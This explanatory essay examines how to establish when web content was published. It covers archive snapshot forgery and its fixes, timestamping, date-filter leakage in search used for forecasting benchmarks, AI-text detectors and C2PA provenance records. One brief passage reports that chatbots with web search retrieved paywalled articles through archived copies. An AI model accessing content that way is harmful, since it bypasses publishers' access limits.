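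This often happens even when nobody intends to deceive. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 study whose title gives its finding, *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*. The problem matters less for an ordinary page of text, because the words are usually in the main file. But if a script builds the page, the words may come from a file with a quite different date.

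### Changing what a snapshot shows

An attacker can exploit this mixing without breaking into the archive. In *Rewriting History* (2017), Lerner, Kohno and Roesner used a 2011 snapshot of the Reuters home page that loaded material from a domain nobody owned any more. They bought the domain and put an absurd headline and pictures there. Everyone who then opened the snapshot saw them, although the archive's stored copy of the page was unchanged. The researchers turned the attack off after confirming that it worked.

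The Reuters page was vulnerable because the replayed copy still fetched some material from the live web. Lerner and colleagues also found that the Wayback Machine served pages from unrelated sites under one address, which disabled the browser rule that keeps one site's scripts away from another's pages. And an attacker could supply a file that the archive had failed to save.

Supplying a missing file is the most useful trick for backdating, because the forger need not have prepared anything in advance. Suppose the owner of the combinatorics site has a genuine snapshot from 2022 that contains only a statement of the problem. The page refers to a script that the archive never saved. In April 2026 the owner writes a new script that inserts the model's proof into the page, puts it at the old address and asks the archive to save it. The next visitor sees the proof under a 2022 banner, but the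 parts have these capture times:

```
main HTML file     3 September 2022
photograph         3 September 2022
style sheet       20 August 2022
script            12 April 2026
```

After the 2017 research, the Wayback Machine began instructing browsers not to load material from the live web. It also added a list, under "About this capture", of when a page's parts were captured. The list would reveal the 2026 script only to readers who opened it.

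Kirchner and colleagues later studied a different attacker, the owner of the archived page. They built websites, had eight archives save them, and then tried to change what the snapshots displayed. They succeeded with seven. In one attack, the page contains code that requests a copy of a script from the year 2050. No such copy exists, so the archive returns the newest one it has. The owner can then change the snapshot at any time by having the archive save a new version of the script. In another attack, code in the snapshot bypasses the archive's defences and fetches new material from the owner's live server.

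The researchers told the archives about these problems in April 2025. By publication, Perma.cc, which a Harvard library group runs for legal and academic citations, had released several fixes, and the Internet Archive had acknowledged the findings and was discussing defences with the researchers.

Both of these attacks require the owner to hide code in the page before the archive saves it. An owner is unlikely to have done that in 2022 just in case a famous proof came along later.

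A website could also deceive any of the eight archives at the moment of capture. The Wayback Machine's crawlers, for instance, used only 19 internet addresses, all on the Internet Archive's own network, so a website could recognise them and send them a different page from the one it showed the public. That can't put a proof from 2026 into a 2022 capture, since the proof didn't exist yet. It could produce a snapshot of a page the public never saw, which weakens the critic's second claim but not the first.

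A fairly simple way to rule out all later changes to the display is to check the stored file. In *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (2017) on DSHR's Blog, the digital-preservation engineer David Rosenthal advises anyone with a critical use, such as legal evidence, to rely on that file rather than on how the page looks. On the Wayback Machine, adding "id_" after the 14-digit timestamp in the address normally returns the file without the archive's own changes. If the proof is in the main HTML file from 2022, a later script did not add it.

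### An archive that altered its own snapshots

The stored file is only as reliable as the people who store it. Kirchner and colleagues found that Archive.today, a popular service with an anonymous operator, was the only one of the eight archives whose snapshots a page's owner could not change afterwards. It removes all scripts and keeps a static copy. This did not stop the operator from altering snapshots in February 2026.

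The affair began with a 2023 blog post in which Jani Patokallio tried to find out who ran Archive.today. In January 2026 visitors discovered that the site had added code to its CAPTCHA page that made their browsers send repeated requests to Patokallio's blog, apparently to overload it.

English Wikipedia linked to Archive.today almost 700,000 times, mostly so that readers could check sources that had disappeared. According to Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, a volunteer editor brought up the script on 5 February, and a formal discussion began two days later. Many editors were reluctant to drop the service because it held the only copy of some sources.

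On 18 February, evidence appeared that the operator had also altered snapshots. The altered snapshots were copies of someone else's blog post, which Patokallio had mentioned in an article about the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack* (2026). That mention is probably why editors examined the post. The name "Nora", an alias of the operator, had become "Jani Patokallio". According to Wikipedia's article on the site, the comment form had changed too, with Patokallio's name replacing "Nora" in "Comment as: Nora".

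The operator later reversed the changes, so a reader who opened those snapshots today would find nothing wrong. The altered versions survive because people saved them in other archives. In a forum discussion, ndiddy links to copies that Megalodon, a Japanese archive, made on 19 and 20 February. ndiddy adds that in snapshots of social media pages, the operator had also replaced the name of the account signed in during the capture with Patokallio's.

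The editors closed the discussion on 20 February and decided to remove all the links. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* puts the number at more than 695,000, on about 400,000 pages. Editors were to replace each link with the original page if it was still online, or with a copy from another archive. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that 15% of the links, or roughly 100,000, had no replacement. French Wikipedia also blacklisted the service, but an administrator declined to block it across all of Wikipedia's sister projects without a wider discussion.

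One editor reasonably objected that a single incident in unusual circumstances was weak evidence against the rest of the archive. The vast majority of Archive.today's snapshots are probably genuine, but readers have no way to tell which ones. In the combinatorics case, a 2022 snapshot from Archive.today alone would be a good reason to look for other evidence, but it would not be enough to prove that the company copied.

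The computer scientist Michael Nelson had warned of this situation in a talk published on DSHR's Blog (2020). He argued that people accept the Wayback Machine so completely as a neutral record of the web's past that they have no plan for an archive that turns out to be wrong or malicious. Outsiders can also compromise an honest archive. In October 2024, attackers stole login data for 31 million Internet Archive accounts and defaced its home page. Users therefore need a way to check an archive's records that doesn't rely on the archive itself.

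### Comparing copies

You can check a snapshot by looking for the same page in another archive. In 2018 the television host Joy-Ann Reid said that hackers had inserted anti-gay posts into the Wayback Machine's copies of her old blog. The Internet Archive found no sign of tampering. Reporters then found the disputed posts in the Library of Congress's web archive and on Archive.today. Rosenthal pointed out in the comments on his 2017 post that a hacker would have had to break into all three archives.

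The three archives were not equally independent. By Rosenthal's account, the Library of Congress used the same capture technology as the Wayback Machine but different storage technology. Its copy was therefore better evidence against later tampering than against a trick during capture, which might have worked on both archives. Archive.today used different technology for both capture and storage, though its copy would be weaker evidence now than it was in 2018.

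Common Crawl has an advantage here because it gives its files away. It publishes a new crawl every month or so, also as WARC files, with an index of addresses, capture times and hashes. Universities and companies have downloaded old crawls. A forger who wanted to add the combinatorics proof to a crawl from 2022 would have to change all those copies, possibly including one held by the accused AI company. Readers also use the raw files directly, so tricks that alter a replayed page don't work.

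A page's presence in one of these crawls also comes much closer to proving the critic's third and fourth claims than a Wayback snapshot does. It shows that a crawler whose output goes into many training datasets collected the page, though the company could still have filtered the page out.

However, Common Crawl covers only part of the web and rarely all of a site. It also gets little text from pages built by scripts, which the Wayback Machine's Save Page Now feature often captures better, so a careful reader would search both archives.

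### Putting an archive under one hash

Keeping independent copies of an archive as large as the Internet Archive is expensive, but publishing a hash costs almost nothing. In 2017 Peter Todd, the creator of OpenTimestamps, used it to timestamp most of the Archive's uploaded files. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes how he combined the hashes of 750 million files in a Merkle tree and put its root into a single Bitcoin transaction.

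The proof for any one file is very short. A balanced tree with 29 levels of pairing has room for 2²⁹ files, about 537 million, which is too few. Thirty levels have room for 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. A proof therefore needs at most 30 hashes to get from the file to the root. At 32 bytes each, that comes to

30 × 32 = 960 bytes,

plus the few steps that connect the root to the block. Without a tree, someone would have had to preserve the whole list of hashes, about 24 gigabytes. A tree over a trillion page snapshots would need only 40 hashes per proof, or 1,280 bytes.

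With such a proof, a reader can detect any change that the Archive or an intruder made to the file after it was stamped. If the Archive's catalogue dates a document to 2005, the proof still shows only that the file existed by 2017.

The timestamps covered books, films, songs, documents and software, but not archived web pages, according to Digital Journal's *Internet Archive ‘carbon dated’ using Bitcoin technology*, which described the work on the Wayback Machine's snapshots as unfinished.

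The project seems to have stayed unfinished. In a Mastodon exchange with verpcr, Todd, posting as pete, wrote that there had been no progress. He said that the project works best with the Internet Archive's cooperation and that, as he understood it, some people there refuse to have anything to do with Bitcoin. This is only Todd's account. verpcr found the refusal strange because the Archive accepts bitcoin donations. According to the exchange, the web page with the 2017 timestamps had also been offline for more than five years. The root is still on the blockchain, but a reader who never saved the proof for a particular file now has no easy way to use it.

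An archive that doesn't want to use Bitcoin could get much the same protection by printing a Merkle root in a newspaper every week. Publishing regularly would matter more than where it published.

### Why can't outsiders just hash the web?

An outsider could try to do this by visiting pages and timestamping their hashes, but many pages change every time they load. The server may insert a new advertisement, a visitor count, or a random code that protects a form from misuse. Two people who open the same article in the same second can therefore receive different bytes, which produce completely different hashes, even though the article's text is identical.

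A hash of a web page is nearly useless unless somebody also keeps the exact file, because nobody can reproduce that file by loading the page again. A copy saved from the Wayback Machine's normal display won't match the hash either, because the archive adds a banner and rewrites the links.

Extracting the article's text and hashing only that removes most of the changing material, but everyone who later checks the hash has to extract the text in exactly the same way, down to the spaces and line breaks. Extraction programs change over the years, so it is probably safest to timestamp both the full WARC record and the extracted text, and to keep both files and a copy of the program.

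A stamped copy from an outsider also doesn't prove that the website ever displayed it. The encryption between a website and a browser doesn't give the visitor a signature they can show to others, and anyone can write an HTML file and stamp it. If a stranger produced a copy of the combinatorics page stamped in 2022, it would prove that the solution existed then, but readers would have to take the stranger's word that it was online.

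An archive could lie about this too, but regular timestamping would force it to lie at the time. An archive that had anchored its records every day since 2021 could not invent a 2022 snapshot in 2026.

### How do courts treat snapshots?

Courts have mostly dealt with the problem by asking for a human witness. In the United States, a party who presents a snapshot must offer evidence that it is what they claim. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court in New York accepted Wayback Machine screenshots after the Internet Archive's office manager testified about how the system works. In 2009, the same court had upheld a decision to exclude Wayback printouts that came without such testimony. Another appeals court held in *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022) that judges may not simply assume a snapshot is accurate, because a private archive's accuracy can reasonably be questioned.

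Usually nobody has to appear in court to authenticate an archived page. The Internet Archive supplies a standard affidavit, and since December 2017 the US federal rules of evidence have allowed a written certificate from a qualified person, including for copies whose hash matches the original. According to the affidavit, the date in a snapshot's address applies to the file at that address, and not necessarily to the images and other files that appear with it.

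The European Patent Office is more willing to trust the Internet Archive. Its examiners often need to know when somebody first described an invention in public. In a 2014 decision, T 286/10, one of its boards of appeal treated the archive's dates as reliable unless the party disputing them gives specific reasons for doubt.

These rules seem sensible for ordinary cases, where nobody has a strong motive or the skill to fake a snapshot. But an affidavit about how an archive normally works would not reveal the 2026 script in the forged combinatorics page. The usual exhibit is a printout or screenshot, which Rosenthal advises against. In a dispute over a famous proof, a court should also ask for the stored WARC record and the capture time of each part of the page.

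### News publishers are blocking the archive

Snapshots of news are becoming harder to find. In January 2026, Nieman Lab reported that publishers including the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* were limiting the Internet Archive's access to their sites because they feared that AI companies would use the Archive to collect their articles. Fortune (2026) reported that by April, 241 sites were blocking the Archive's crawler, including those of 23 news organisations.

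In May, Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local news sites in the United States that limited the Archive's access. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) presents this as a steep rise. But the May figure covers only local American sites, so it is hard to compare with the earlier one. Many of the sites belong to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper publishers, so a few corporate decisions can remove hundreds of towns' news from the record.

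Publishers gave somewhat different reasons:

- A *New York Times* spokesperson said the Wayback Machine gives AI companies and others "unfettered access" to its articles without permission, as MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard* reports.
- Robert Hahn of the *Guardian* was more worried about the Archive's interface for programs, which AI companies could use to extract articles in bulk. In remarks quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*, he called the Wayback Machine itself "less risky".
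- The *Financial Times* blocks all bots that try to copy its paywalled articles, and the Archive's is one of them.
- The *Baltimore Banner* feared that chatbots would cite its stories improperly, according to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026).

Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, called these concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). He wrote that the Archive limits how fast visitors can download pages, filters and monitors traffic, and responds to new kinds of scraping. The Archive has since cited restrictions on bulk downloads and work with the internet company Cloudflare on monitoring bots.

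"Unfounded" seems too strong, because the journalist Henk van Ess found in 2025 that chatbots with web search were accessing paywalled articles through archived copies. In one case, ChatGPT retrieved an *Economist* article from Archive.today.

Archiving a page can also draw crawlers to the original. Perma.cc publishes a list of newly saved addresses. After Kirchner and colleagues saved 195 test pages on Perma.cc, the pages received 2,759 requests from unrelated visitors within a week. Most came from a search-index company and from ByteDance, whose crawler gathers training data for language models. The same number of pages saved in the Wayback Machine received 95 requests.

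Still, the blocks harm the historical record more than they harm AI companies, which have other ways to get news articles. Nelson similarly described the Internet Archive and Common Crawl as good guys suffering collateral damage in The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. Publishers can keep their own archives, but those don't help when the publisher itself changed the story. If the *New York Times* silently rewrites an article in 2027, there may be no outside copy to reveal the change.

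### What does a missing snapshot show?

Suppose the Wayback Machine has no copy of the combinatorics page from before May 2026. This usually gives the company only weak evidence that the page is new, because the archive never visits many obscure pages.

The owner may also have hidden the old copies. During the dispute over Joy-Ann Reid's blog, somebody added a line to the live site's instructions for crawlers, and the Wayback Machine automatically stopped displaying all of the blog's earlier snapshots. The Archive no longer handles such instructions that way, but owners can still ask it to exclude their sites. Volunteers revised Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine* more than 130 times between December 2025 and August 2026.

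A gap in the snapshots matters more if the archive visited the site often. Let *c* be the chance that the archive would have saved the page before May 2026 if the page had been online since 2021. A page made in April 2026 would almost certainly have no snapshot from before May. Finding none therefore multiplies the odds that the page is genuine by about 1 − *c*.

For an obscure site, *c* might be 0.2. A reader who began at 50% would lower the probability that the page is genuine to 44%. If the archive had saved every other page on the site each month, *c* might be 0.95, and the probability would fall to about 5%.

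An old snapshot of the same address that lacks the proof would help the company far more. If the stored file from 3 March 2024 contains the problem and no solution, either the solution went up later or the site sent the crawler a different page. The owner could still have written the proof in 2021 and kept it on a laptop, but the model could not have learned it from a page that didn't yet contain it.

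## Can a date be read from the page or the text itself?

Most web pages have neither a timestamp nor a useful old snapshot, so people fall back on the dates that come with the page. The combinatorics page could have several: "14 May 2021" under the title, another date in the page's code, a creation date inside a PDF and a Git history of the source file. The site's owner could have set them all in an afternoon, so their agreement is weak evidence that the date is right.

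| Date | Who can set it | How it goes wrong without fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Printed on the page | Whoever runs the site | The owner edits an old page and leaves the date alone |
| In the page's code | The owner or the publishing software | The software fills in the date of an event, or of a redesign |
| On a file | Anyone who has the file | Copying or unpacking the file resets the date |
| Inside a PDF | The author, through the computer's clock | Exporting the document again gives it a new date |
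| In a Git history | Whoever saves the version | Reorganising the history changes the dates |
| In search results | The search engine, partly from the dates above | The engine misreads the page or misses an update |

Honest mistakes can also make a text look too new. LaTeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use, has a command that prints the date someone last processed the file, so a proof written in 2021 may carry a date from 2026.

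Many pages have no date. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for questions about future events. Only 36.8% of the documents had a date, and 6.7% of those dates were later than the day of the search. Most of these future dates came from pages about upcoming events, such as match previews that gave the date of the match. The website later replaces the preview with the result but keeps the date.

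### Git dates

People sometimes point to a Git history to show who had an idea first. Each saved version, or commit, has two dates. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) explains that the author date records when somebody originally made the change, and the commit date records when somebody applied it to a particular copy of the project. Users can set both dates, which can also change without any intent to deceive. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) points out that a rebase, a common operation that reapplies a series of changes on top of a newer version, alters the timestamps of all those changes.

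Researchers who study software often accept these dates anyway. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019) used them to find when files first appeared in Software Heritage, the largest archive of source code. The paper acknowledges that people can forge them but, like earlier studies, treats forgery as marginal. *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects* (2014) found impossible dates, some as late as the 22nd century, in fewer than one case in a thousand.

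That is probably good enough for statistics about thousands of projects whose developers had no reason to lie. It is little help with a disputed proof, because a plausible false date, such as 14 May 2021, would not stand out. According to *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025), almost no studies have examined how often people rewrite their histories.

Git makes it hard to change, unnoticed, a history that other people already have. Each version's identifier is a hash of its contents, its dates and the identifier of the version before it, so changing an old date changes every later identifier. Anyone who copied the project in 2022 could notice the change. But if nobody copied it, the owner could have built the whole history in April 2026. The date when a hosting service or Software Heritage received the files is much better evidence, because the author doesn't control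 it.

### What search engines' date filters let through

A reader might search Google for the proof's key lemma and limit the results to those from before June 2025. If the page appears, Google has given it an early date but may have taken that date from the page itself.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gave early examples of search-engine date filters failing. Searches for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 and for "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 still let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in retrospective forecasting, where a model predicts a past event using only documents from before the question opened.

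They took 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, generated 10 to 20 searches for each, and set the date filter's cutoff to the day the question opened. Google returned 38,879 pages, and DuckDuckGo returned 34,454 for 389 of the questions. About a third of the pages from each engine contained information from after the cutoff.

The open model gpt-oss-120b then scored each page from 0 to 4. A page scored 0 if it had no later information or none that mattered. The table explains the other scores, using the researchers' example question of whether countries X and Y will ratify a treaty. Each percentage is the share of questions with at least one page at that score or higher.

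| Score | Later information on the page | Example | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the topic, but no help | The treaty's office renamed a working group | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A weak hint | X joined a related initiative | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | A major clue | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer | The official registry settles the question | 41.0% | 54.8% |

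Two people scored 134 pages to check the model. Its scores matched theirs exactly on 76.1% of the pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same score, and were usually one step away when they differed. Its weighted kappa was 0.85. This measure of agreement penalises large differences most and equals 1 when all scores match. For direct answers, the model's F1 score was 0.82. F1 combines the share of real cases the model found with the share of its finds that were correct, and its maximum is also 1.

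The judge was therefore fairly good, but the percentages for whole questions are less certain than they look. A question counts as leaked if any of its roughly 100 pages leaks. Even if no pages leaked, a judge that wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200 would flag about 39% of the questions. A check on 134 pages cannot rule out an error rate that small.

### The effect on forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from the outcome. For a yes-or-no question it is

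(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one direct answer. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.244 without documents and 0.242 with pages that contained no later information. With the pages scored 3 or 4, the average fell to 0.108, about what a forecaster would get by assigning the right answer a 67% probability every time. A benchmark that relied on the date filter could make a model look much better at forecasting than it is.

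The size of this effect is uncertain because the same model was both judge and forecaster, and the judge knew the outcome. If it misread a harmless page as revealing the right answer, the forecaster would probably misread it the same way and do well by accident. The 93 questions were also among the worst affected, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. The audit covered only two search engines and one forecasting site, used only selected passages from very long pages, and didn't test remedies such as frozen snapshots.

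Still, its examples make it easy to see how later information gets past a filter:

- Owners update their pages. A database of North Korean missile launches, first published in 2017, passed a filter set to November 2021 but listed launches through 2023.
- New material appears next to old articles. An article from 2016 contained nothing recent, but a list of related stories on the page mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
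- An omission can give away the answer. For a question from October 2021 about a war between the United States and Iran by 2024, the filter let through a CNN timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war. The page's web address even contains "2025/06".
- A page's own date can be wrong. A page from the Council on Foreign Relations gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A program that double-checked the date on the page would have accepted it.

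More than 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained information from after the cutoff, compared with about 27% for 2025, presumably because the owners of the pages with older cutoffs had had more time to change them.

In a newer test, Tao and colleagues saved search results while questions were still open in September 2026, then repeated some of the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. Despite the date filters, a judge model found results that practically stated the outcome for 43% of the questions on Serper, which passes on Google's results, 60% on Tavily and 92% on Exa. In the Tavily results saved beforehand, it flagged only 10%, mostly because of false alarms or facts that were already public, so false alarms explain only a small part of the problem. Exa did worst because its filter let through every page without a date, which was 61% of its results.

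Stricter filters would reject undated pages, including genuinely old ones. The combinatorics page's presence or absence in a filtered search is therefore very weak evidence of when it went online.

### Anachronisms

The text itself can sometimes refute an early date. If the proof cites a paper from February 2026 or uses a term coined in 2024, this version cannot be from 2021. Lorenzo Valla used the same reasoning in 1440 against the Donation of Constantine, a decree that supposedly gave the pope power over the western Roman Empire. The decree mentions Constantinople as the seat of a patriarch, but Constantine hadn't yet founded the city at the decree's supposed date.

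An anachronism gives an earliest possible date only for the present version. The owner may have written the proof in 2021 and added the citation later.

The absence of anachronisms cannot confirm an early date, because a careful forger leaves them out. It is stronger evidence when anachronisms are harder to avoid. If a forgery would contain a detectable anachronism with probability *a*, finding none multiplies the odds that the text is genuine by 1/(1 − *a*). For a long diary full of news and prices, *a* might be 0.9, and a reader who was 50% confident that the diary was genuine would become 91% confident. For three pages of combinatorics, *a* might be 0.05, and the reader's confidence would rise from 50% to only 51%.

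Some anachronisms are unlikely rather than impossible. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations of why blood flows, one from an 1888 medical textbook that uses the phrase "real cause" and one from a modern language model that uses "primary driver". The words "primary" and "driver" both existed in 1888, but the phrase is rare before 1960. One such phrase is weak evidence that a text was written later, but a program can combine the evidence from many.

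### Dating a text by its language

*It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how computers answer questions about time, calls this task document dating. An early method, from 2005, modeled the word frequencies of each period and looked for the period that best fit the text. Underwood and colleagues trained a neural network on 66,000 passages from the 1700s to the 2020s. On passages from 1831 to 1930, its error was 16.7 years, by a measure that rewards both accurate and precise predictions. Longer passages are easier to date, but the combinatorics dispute is about a gap of only five years.

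A text's language also can't show when somebody made a particular copy. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) excludes literary works from its test of dating Greek papyri, because a program given only the text would date a first-century copy of Homer by Homer's language.

A forger can now also imitate the language of a period. Underwood and colleagues asked models to write as if in a given year. Their dating program placed GPT-6 Astra's answers only four years too late on average, and its errors were distributed almost exactly as they were for genuine passages. A second program, trained to recognise machine imitations, gave GPT-6 Astra only 24 out of 100 for authenticity. But a version of the older GPT-4.1 with extra training scored 88, and the researchers advise against giving this measure much weight because such training raises the score so easily. The English of 2021 is presumably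 easier to imitate than that of 1884.

### Can an AI-text detector refute an old date?

Machine authorship can show that a page is newer than its claimed date. If a current chatbot wrote a page, the page can't be from 2021. Finding that a person wrote the page doesn't help date it, because people still write.

The best detectors now make very few mistakes on clean English text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose models that they simply asked who wrote a text. Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Even with no false positives in a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as about 0.03%.

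Other tests on older human writing gave similar results. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detector GPTZero on applications to a master's program. It flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on human texts, but it tested only 200. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human writing would still make no mistakes on a sample of that size 13% of the time.

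AI-written proofs are harder to detect than ordinary AI-written prose. *SnapJudge* (2026) compared detectors at a setting that wrongly flags 0.1% of human texts. Pangram 4 caught 87.1% of narrative prose by leading models but only 65.6% of their proofs. Given the LaTeX source instead of plain text, it caught 87.5% of the proofs. An investigator should therefore ask the owner of the combinatorics page for the source file, even though the file's date is worthless as evidence.

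The investigator should also remove the date from the text. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before chatbots. On texts that a machine had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4% when it used this argument. Changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered at most four of its verdicts, so it may have relied on the date mainly when it had little other evidence.

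### A million old pages

Even a detector with a low error rate can flag mostly genuine pages when it is used to search a large archive for backdated synthetic text. Suppose a million pages carry dates from before 2022, but 1,000 of them are machine-written fakes. A detector that catches 97% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would flag 970 of the fakes and 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine pages. Only about 9% of the flagged pages would be fakes.

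With *p* again for the true share of machine-written pages, *s* for the catch rate and *e* for the false-flag rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*).

| Human pages wrongly flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 44,955 | 970 | 2% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 970 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 970 | 91% |

The 4.5% row uses the false-flag rate that Visokay and colleagues measured for their main detector, which is free. It wrongly flagged about 60,000 of their 1.34 million English-only pages from before 2022. The mistakes clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates often triggered them. A second detector, Binoculars, wrongly flagged 3.0%. The two detectors' mistakes were almost independent, so flagging a page only when both detectors did would have reduced false flags to about 0.3% of English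 pages, but it would also have missed more machine-written text.

The calculation is very different for a single page already under suspicion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody pasted the model's proof into the combinatorics page. Based on Pangram 4's results on plain-text proofs, a flag would raise that probability to 99.8%, while the absence of a flag would lower it only to 26%.

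That 99.8% rests on the assumption that no machine has edited a genuine page since 2021. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the effect of such editing on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but after a light edit by a language model, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The owner of the combinatorics page could therefore say that they wrote the proof in 2021 and asked a chatbot to tidy the English in 2026. A detector could not refute this, though a record of which tool edited the file, and when, might.

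## What do provenance labels and watermarks add?

A *provenance record* is signed information, attached to a file, about who made or edited it, when, and with what tool. The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls its records Content Credentials. A *watermark* is a pattern that an AI system hides in the wording of its output, so it needs no attachment.

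### How software makes a Content Credential

Suppose a mathematician exports a proof as a PDF from an editor that supports the format. Under C2PA's specification, the editor works through these steps:

1. It writes *assertions*, separate statements about the file, such as which program created it and whether an AI tool changed it. One assertion holds a hash of the file, leaving out the space reserved for the record.
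2. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a *claim*, together with its own name.
3. It signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It attaches the certificate that links the key to its owner.
5. If possible, it has a time-stamping authority stamp the signature, and adds the resulting RFC 3161 token. This step is optional.

To verify the record, a program checks the signature and traces the certificate to an organisation on its list of trusted issuers. It should also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. Then it hashes the assertions and the file again and compares the results with the record.

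No step tests whether the assertions are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a record claiming human authorship can pass every check even if an AI model made the file. The specification separates "created" assertions, which the signer vouches for, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere. If the mathematician types "written on 14 May 2021" into a form, that date belongs among the gathered assertions, which the signer doesn't vouch for.

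### Which date counts?

A record may contain a date in an assertion, a signing time that the signer's software fills in, and a timestamp from an outside authority. Only the timestamp is independent of the signer. A verifier may check the claimed signing time against the certificate's validity period, but a mismatch produces a note rather than a failure.

The timestamp covers the signature, the signature covers the claim, and the claim covers the hash of the file. The timestamp therefore sets the latest date at which the whole file could have been created. It also determines what happens if something goes wrong with the certificate.

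| What happens after signing | Record without a timestamp | Record with a timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate expires | The record stops being valid | It stays valid if the certificate was valid at the stamped time |
| The issuer revokes the certificate | The record stops being valid | It stays valid if the stamped time is before the revocation |
| Someone steals the signing key | The thief can claim an earlier signing time | The thief can't get a timestamp from before the theft |

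A thief who uses the key before anyone notices the theft can still produce records that look genuine. The specification also doesn't require a check on whether the time-stamping authority's certificate has been revoked, so a forger with the authority's stolen key might succeed. The specification permits keys on P-256, the curve that came under suspicion in December 2026.

If the editor was offline, somebody can add a timestamp later. C2PA's implementation guidance describes this as "proof of existence", but it proves only that the file existed by that later date. C2PA published the first version of its specification in December 2021, so no genuine C2PA record could show that the combinatorics page existed in May of that year.

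Even a carefully designed provenance system depends on what verifiers check. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* describes how a user called Horshack showed that a Nikon camera could sign false images. Nikon announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued. But according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), cameras that had not connected to Nikon's online service could keep signing. Online verification tools also kept accepting the pictures because they didn't check for revocation, although C2PA's software included code to do so.

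### Attaching a record to plain text

A PDF or photograph can hold a provenance record that the reader doesn't see, but plain text is only a series of characters. Someone who copies a paragraph from a web page into an email normally copies only the words.

Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification offers three ways to attach a record to text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements them. Encypher sells related services and helped write this part of the specification.

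- On a web page, a tag in the page's code contains the record or links to it.
- In a program or another structured file, a comment does the same.
- In plain text, invisible characters at the end spell out the record.

The invisible characters come from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Unicode has 256 *variation selectors*, which normally choose between versions of the character before them and are invisible on their own. A byte has 256 possible values, so each byte of the record can become one selector. A 5,000-byte record adds 5,000 invisible characters, which take up about 20,000 bytes in the usual encoding.

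To check the text, a verifier removes the selectors, converts the remaining characters to a standard form and hashes them. This works if somebody copied the whole text. A copy of only the first paragraph won't include the record, and a copy of only the last paragraph may include it, but the hash won't match. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library, the specification reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible.

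*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested how many of 130 invisible characters inserted into a text survived different kinds of handling. The characters were not a C2PA record, so the results are only a rough guide to how well one would survive.

| Handling | Characters left, out of 130 |
|---|---|
| Git, Reddit, LinkedIn or Wikipedia | 130 |
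| Chat window of DeepSeek or Le Chat | 130 |
| Chat window of ChatGPT | 32 |
| Copying from a PDF in Chrome | 19 |
| Copying from a PDF in Acrobat | 6 |
| Copying from a PDF in Firefox | 0 |
| Cleaning steps of the training datasets C4, Dolma and FineWeb | 130 |
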